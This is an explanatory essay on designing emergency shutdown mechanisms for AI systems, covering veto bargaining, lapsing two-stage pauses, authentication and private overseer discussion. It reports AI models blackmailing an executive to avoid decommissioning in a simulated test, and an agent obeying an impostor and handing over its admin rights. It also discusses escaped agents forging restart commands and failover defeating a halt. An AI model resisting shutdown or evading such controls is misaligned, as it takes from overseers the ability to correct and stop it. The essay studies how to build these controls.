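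Scher and colleagues try to limit the bargaining by starting with two Council members, and they leave negotiators to decide who else should join. A small Council can act faster, but the countries outside it would have to accept restrictions they couldn't block. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every country, but acknowledge that militarily and economically powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests. Those countries might demand seats on the Council with veto power.

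The founders of the United Nations faced the same demand for a veto, and the great powers would probably not have joined without one. At the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy in front of the smaller countries' delegates to show that rejecting the veto would mean having no Charter.

An off switch that gives each country a veto could prevent more harm than a more effective one that is less likely to be adopted. Suppose a rule that lets any country halt dangerous AI alone would stop 95% of emergencies but has only a 20% chance of adoption, while a rule that gives each country a veto over halting would stop 50% but has a 60% chance. Taking the chance of adoption into account, the first rule would stop 19% of emergencies on average and the second 30%. The first would be the better proposal only if its chance of adoption were above about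 32%. These figures are invented, and negotiators would have to guess the real ones.

A country's reason for wanting a veto also matters. If it mainly fears a rival's AI, the right to refuse the rival's licences protects it better than a veto over halts. If it mainly fears that others will switch off its hospitals and factories, it will want the power to prevent a halt. Most governments probably have both fears. Requiring any two of three signatures would protect a country from a single hostile rival, but not from two acting together.

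Barnett and Scher suggest that a basic version of the switch might work only within the United States. It would need no foreign signatures, but it would not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A national switch may still be enough for an emergency involving one system. An American order could have stopped the models behind the July attack on Hugging Face, once officials knew whose they were.

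## Can a stop be quick to order and hard to abuse?

Anyone who can stop an AI system without asking others can also stop it by mistake or for a bad reason. This is the main objection to letting one person halt a system, and it becomes more serious as more people depend on AI. A designer can answer much of this objection by letting one person start a halt but requiring several people to prolong it.

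### What a mistaken stop can break

Stopping one machine can disable another that depends on it. Perez describes a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil that was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, on the night of 5 July 2013. Its lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters followed the railway's instructions and shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers. They didn't know that this left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without them, so it rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

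An AI model may support other systems in the same way. SB 1047, the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to take into account the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Perez found only one other proposal that addresses this risk, the AI Kill Switch Act. The SB 1047 clause didn't specify how much disruption was acceptable, so a developer reluctant to stop could have cited it as a reason to wait.

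A worldwide outage of Anthropic's Claude models on 2 June 2026 was an accidental test of what businesses lose when AI systems stop. Thoughtworks' *Claude outage, June 2026*, a consultancy's commentary, lists the usual effects of such a failure: customer-support bots and data processing stop, and programmers lose their assistants. Ten days later, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the government's orders. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article by a director at the IT company Origina, argues that many organisations then found that an outside decision had removed a business-critical capability overnight. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, the chief executive of Keeper Security, says that smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models, while large companies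 can afford a wider range.

These warnings come largely from people who sell security or continuity services, and they describe lost work, not injuries. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. A false stop could do much more harm in a hospital that used AI to sort emergency patients, but none of these cases measures that harm.

The usual advice is to have a second supplier ready. An executive interviewed in IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* would ideally have customers switch "in a matter of seconds". That would make a false stop less disruptive, but it could also defeat a real one. If an agent's program automatically switches to another company's model when the first stops responding, stopping the first model doesn't stop the agent. Automatic switching therefore needs an exception for any agent that someone has deliberately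 halted.

Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI stoppage, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water. He finds no such duty in existing law. If this backup service halves the harm from a false stop, a missed stop becomes twice as bad by comparison, which favours requiring fewer approvals for a stop.

### Stops for the wrong reasons

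A government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A blacklist doesn't switch anything off, but an official with the same motive could misuse a shutdown order. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that the June order to Anthropic followed no coherent standard for using such power. A cloud company could also call a commercial dispute an emergency and cut off a customer that competes with it.

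An impostor can also order a stop. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did so, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights to him. The fault was in how the agent recognised its owner, and requiring more approvals wouldn't have helped if the agent had accepted several false names as readily as one.

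Some people will press an emergency button without a good reason. Perez reports that one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of the passenger alarm in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Britain still lets any passenger raise the alarm, and fines those who do so without reasonable cause.

### A pause that lapses

Suppose any one of five officers can pause an AI system for 24 hours, after which it runs again unless three of them have confirmed the pause. With the response times and error rates used earlier, the first pause in a real emergency comes after about 4 minutes on average, compared with 15.7 minutes to collect three approvals. At least one officer will pause the system in 22.6% of false alarms, but three will confirm the pause in only 0.12%. In 0.86% of real emergencies, however, fewer than three officers will confirm the pause,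 so the system will run again too early.

The faster start matters most when a stop must come before a certain time to prevent the damage. In the earlier example of an agent that finishes copying files after ten minutes, one officer acting alone acts in time in 89% of emergencies, while a group that waits for three approvals does so in only 24%.

The rule still causes many short interruptions. If the officers receive 90 false alarms a year, they will pause the system unnecessarily about 20 times, and if each pause lasts the full day, the system will be off for nearly three weeks. The officers can avoid most of this downtime if any three of them may end a pause early. When one officer raises a false alarm and the other four see no danger, three of those four will answer within about 22 minutes on average.

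All these figures are based on the assumption that people judge no better after a day than they did at first. With time to read logs and question colleagues, they should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, unless they all rely on the same misleading dashboard. Officers may also be more willing to act, and less tempted to leave the job to someone else, if a mistake would set the company back an hour instead of a month.

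One loophole needs closing. An officer who loses the vote could pause the system again the next day, and the day after that. A second pause on the same evidence should therefore need three approvals from the start. A thief who stole one officer's password could then keep the system off for a day at most. If each password has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least one is 4.9%, while the chance of getting three or more is about one in 100,000. (A single break-in at the company that issues the passwords could of course expose all five.)

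American environmental law has a similar rule. According to Perez, the Clean Air Act lets the regulator issue an emergency order on its own for up to 60 days when suing first is impractical. Ackerman's rising supermajorities would add further votes later, but a one-day pause needs only the first vote. The two-stage rule with five officers is untested for AI, and the percentages above come from invented error rates.

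### If the system stays off instead

The designer could reverse the default, so that a paused system stays off after 24 hours unless three officers vote to restart it. As with the majority rules for Ann, Ben and Carla, this change matters only when someone is absent. In the lower half of the table, each officer is assumed to have a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable all day.

| | Runs again unless three confirm the pause | Stays off unless three vote to restart |
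|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes: real emergencies missed or released too early | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Everyone votes: false alarms that keep the system off for more than a day | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Some absent: real emergencies missed or released too early | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Some absent: false alarms that keep the system off for more than a day | 0.09% | 1.6% |

If one alarm in ten is real, keeping the system off is the better default when releasing a dangerous system would do more than about three times as much harm as a long false stop. A system that could attack other companies easily meets that condition, but one that controls a city's water supply may not.

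Named deputies would make the choice less important. If each officer has a deputy who is also unreachable one day in ten, independently of the officer, someone can fill each seat 99% of the time. Under the lapsing rule, the share of real emergencies missed or released too early then falls from 5.1% to 1.1%, while false pauses rarely outlast the day. That is a large gain from naming five more people, although nothing comparable seems to have been measured for AI systems.

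The default also affects who benefits from obstruction. If a pause lapses unless officers vote to extend it, a manager who wants a profitable system back on can end the pause by keeping three officers out of the meeting. If the system stays off until officers vote to restart it, an officer who wants it off can block the restart by keeping others away.

Aviation regulators choose to keep a grounded aircraft out of service until it is fixed. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019 with no end date, letting those already in the air finish their flights. It lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Perez thinks AI governance has no counterpart to this sequence of halt, repair and proof. The long grounding was tolerable partly because airlines could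 use other aircraft, which is another reason for businesses to have a substitute for any AI model they can't do without.

### Limits on the order

Perez would require emergency orders to name the activity to be stopped, spare other users as far as possible and give reasons. Each order would also state the conditions for restarting and who could certify that they had been met. It would expire after a short period unless officials showed again that it was necessary, and the people affected could get a prompt review. No AI law he examined has all of these limits, but officials in other fields have used most of them.

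Software companies already sell tools for stopping AI agents selectively. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a part of Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce claims that an agent can't evade the order, but a vendor's claim is weaker evidence than an independent test.

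When the source of the danger is unclear, it makes more sense to pause everything briefly and then release the parts that are clearly safe than to start with the narrowest stop. If damage doubles every 20 minutes, it will grow by about 40% in the ten minutes an operator spends finding out that halting one agent wasn't enough.

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the suspension, partly because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. According to Perez, deepwater permits fell by about 71% and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Officials had to defend their reasoning in court, but the review neither ended the halt quickly nor reversed the losses. Reconsideration and appeal under the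 AI Kill Switch Act might also come too late for a small company.

Requiring written reasons need not delay a halt if the person who orders it can write them down an hour afterwards. Written reasons would also make political misuse easier to detect, since a reviewer could compare the stated danger with the evidence.

When a halt on an AI system is due to expire, officials may struggle to prove again that it is necessary, because a system that is off produces no new signs of danger even if the fault remains. A better test for renewal would be whether anyone has repaired the fault, which is the test the aviation regulator applied.

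*Authenticated commands.* A system should check who is ordering it to stop, and Perez adds that the check must run on equipment the agent can't alter. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Authentication can also prevent the only person present from stopping a system. Perez imagines an AI agent overheating a kitchen oven while the only person home is a child who has no account or password. He proposes that physical equipment controlled by an agent should have a marked manual switch that anyone can use. That seems right for an oven, where a false stop spoils a meal. A command that could stop a model for millions of users needs stronger proof of identity. A command to restart a dangerous model needs the strongest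 proof, because an escaped agent might forge the command.

ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's case for faster shutdowns, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. A shared list of duty officers would shorten the time needed to reach them, and a rehearsal would show which phone numbers no longer work.

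Most organisations seem to lack a tested way to shut down a running AI agent. ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks had none. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

Rehearsal may not be enough. Airline pilots have the authority to abandon a landing and circle round, they train to do it, and the rules require it when the approach becomes unstable. Yet Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report which found that they do it in only about 3% of unstable approaches, perhaps because they expect the landing to turn out well. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that are hard to ignore, and overseers of AI systems may need them too.

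### Talking where the system can't listen

A committee deciding whether to keep a system off has to discuss the system's faults, and the system might observe that discussion. Critch and Krueger want overseers to have somewhere to talk that the system can't observe, because a system that learned of a shutdown proposal might resist it. They compare this to a performance review, in which colleagues speak more freely if the employee isn't in the room.

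Experiments give this worry some support. Perez cites an Anthropic study in which leading models worked in a simulated company that threatened to decommission them. Several blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. The situation was contrived, but the rate of resistance to shutdown was still about 16% in a separate test with more realistic situations. Even the lower rate would be a good reason to keep the minutes of the meeting where the system can't read them.

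Critch and Krueger start with ordinary building security and encryption. They also suggest designing the system to ignore private discussions that leak, using methods developed to stop algorithms from discriminating by race or sex. But if the system never acts on leaked discussions, its overseers may not notice the leak. If someone later disabled this safeguard, the system would have a large store of secrets to use. They also consider systems that predict how a committee would decide to serve it better, and acknowledge that this aim conflicts with privacy.

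The two-stage pause is a simpler answer because the first officer can turn the system off alone, without telling anyone beforehand, and the officers hold their discussion afterward. This works only if the pause covers every copy of the system and any other agent that might pass messages to it.

### Keeping one person from taking over

Shared control also protects against a person who wants a powerful AI system for himself. A chief executive or head of state with sole command of such a system could use it to spy on opponents or break into their computers, without the cooperation of the many people once needed to carry out such orders. Critch and Krueger describe a milder case, in which two institutes distrust each other's plans for a new AI technology and each agrees to give the other some direct control over how it uses it.

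This is a strong argument for requiring several people's consent to *run* a system. Requiring their consent to stop it would have the opposite effect, though the argument is sometimes used to support that too. If all five officers had to agree to a halt, a usurper among them could keep his system running by refusing. He would have to win over or remove the other four before he started if any one officer could pause it.

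After the first day, the outcome again depends on what happens when too few officers vote. If a pause lapses without three confirmations, someone who wants to keep the system running needs two colleagues not to vote. If the system stays off until three officers vote to restart it, he needs two colleagues to vote with him openly, which is harder to arrange. Neither rule helps if he also owns the servers and can rewrite the software that counts the votes. The officers' switch therefore has to depend on something he doesn't control, such as chip licences that other organisations must sign.

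A usurper could also abuse the power to pause. If an AI system guards a country's computer networks, one disloyal officer could switch it off just before an attack, and 24 hours might be long enough for the attack to succeed. For such a system, it would be safer to require two of the five officers to agree to a pause, because he would then need an accomplice, but the average wait would rise from 4 minutes to 9.
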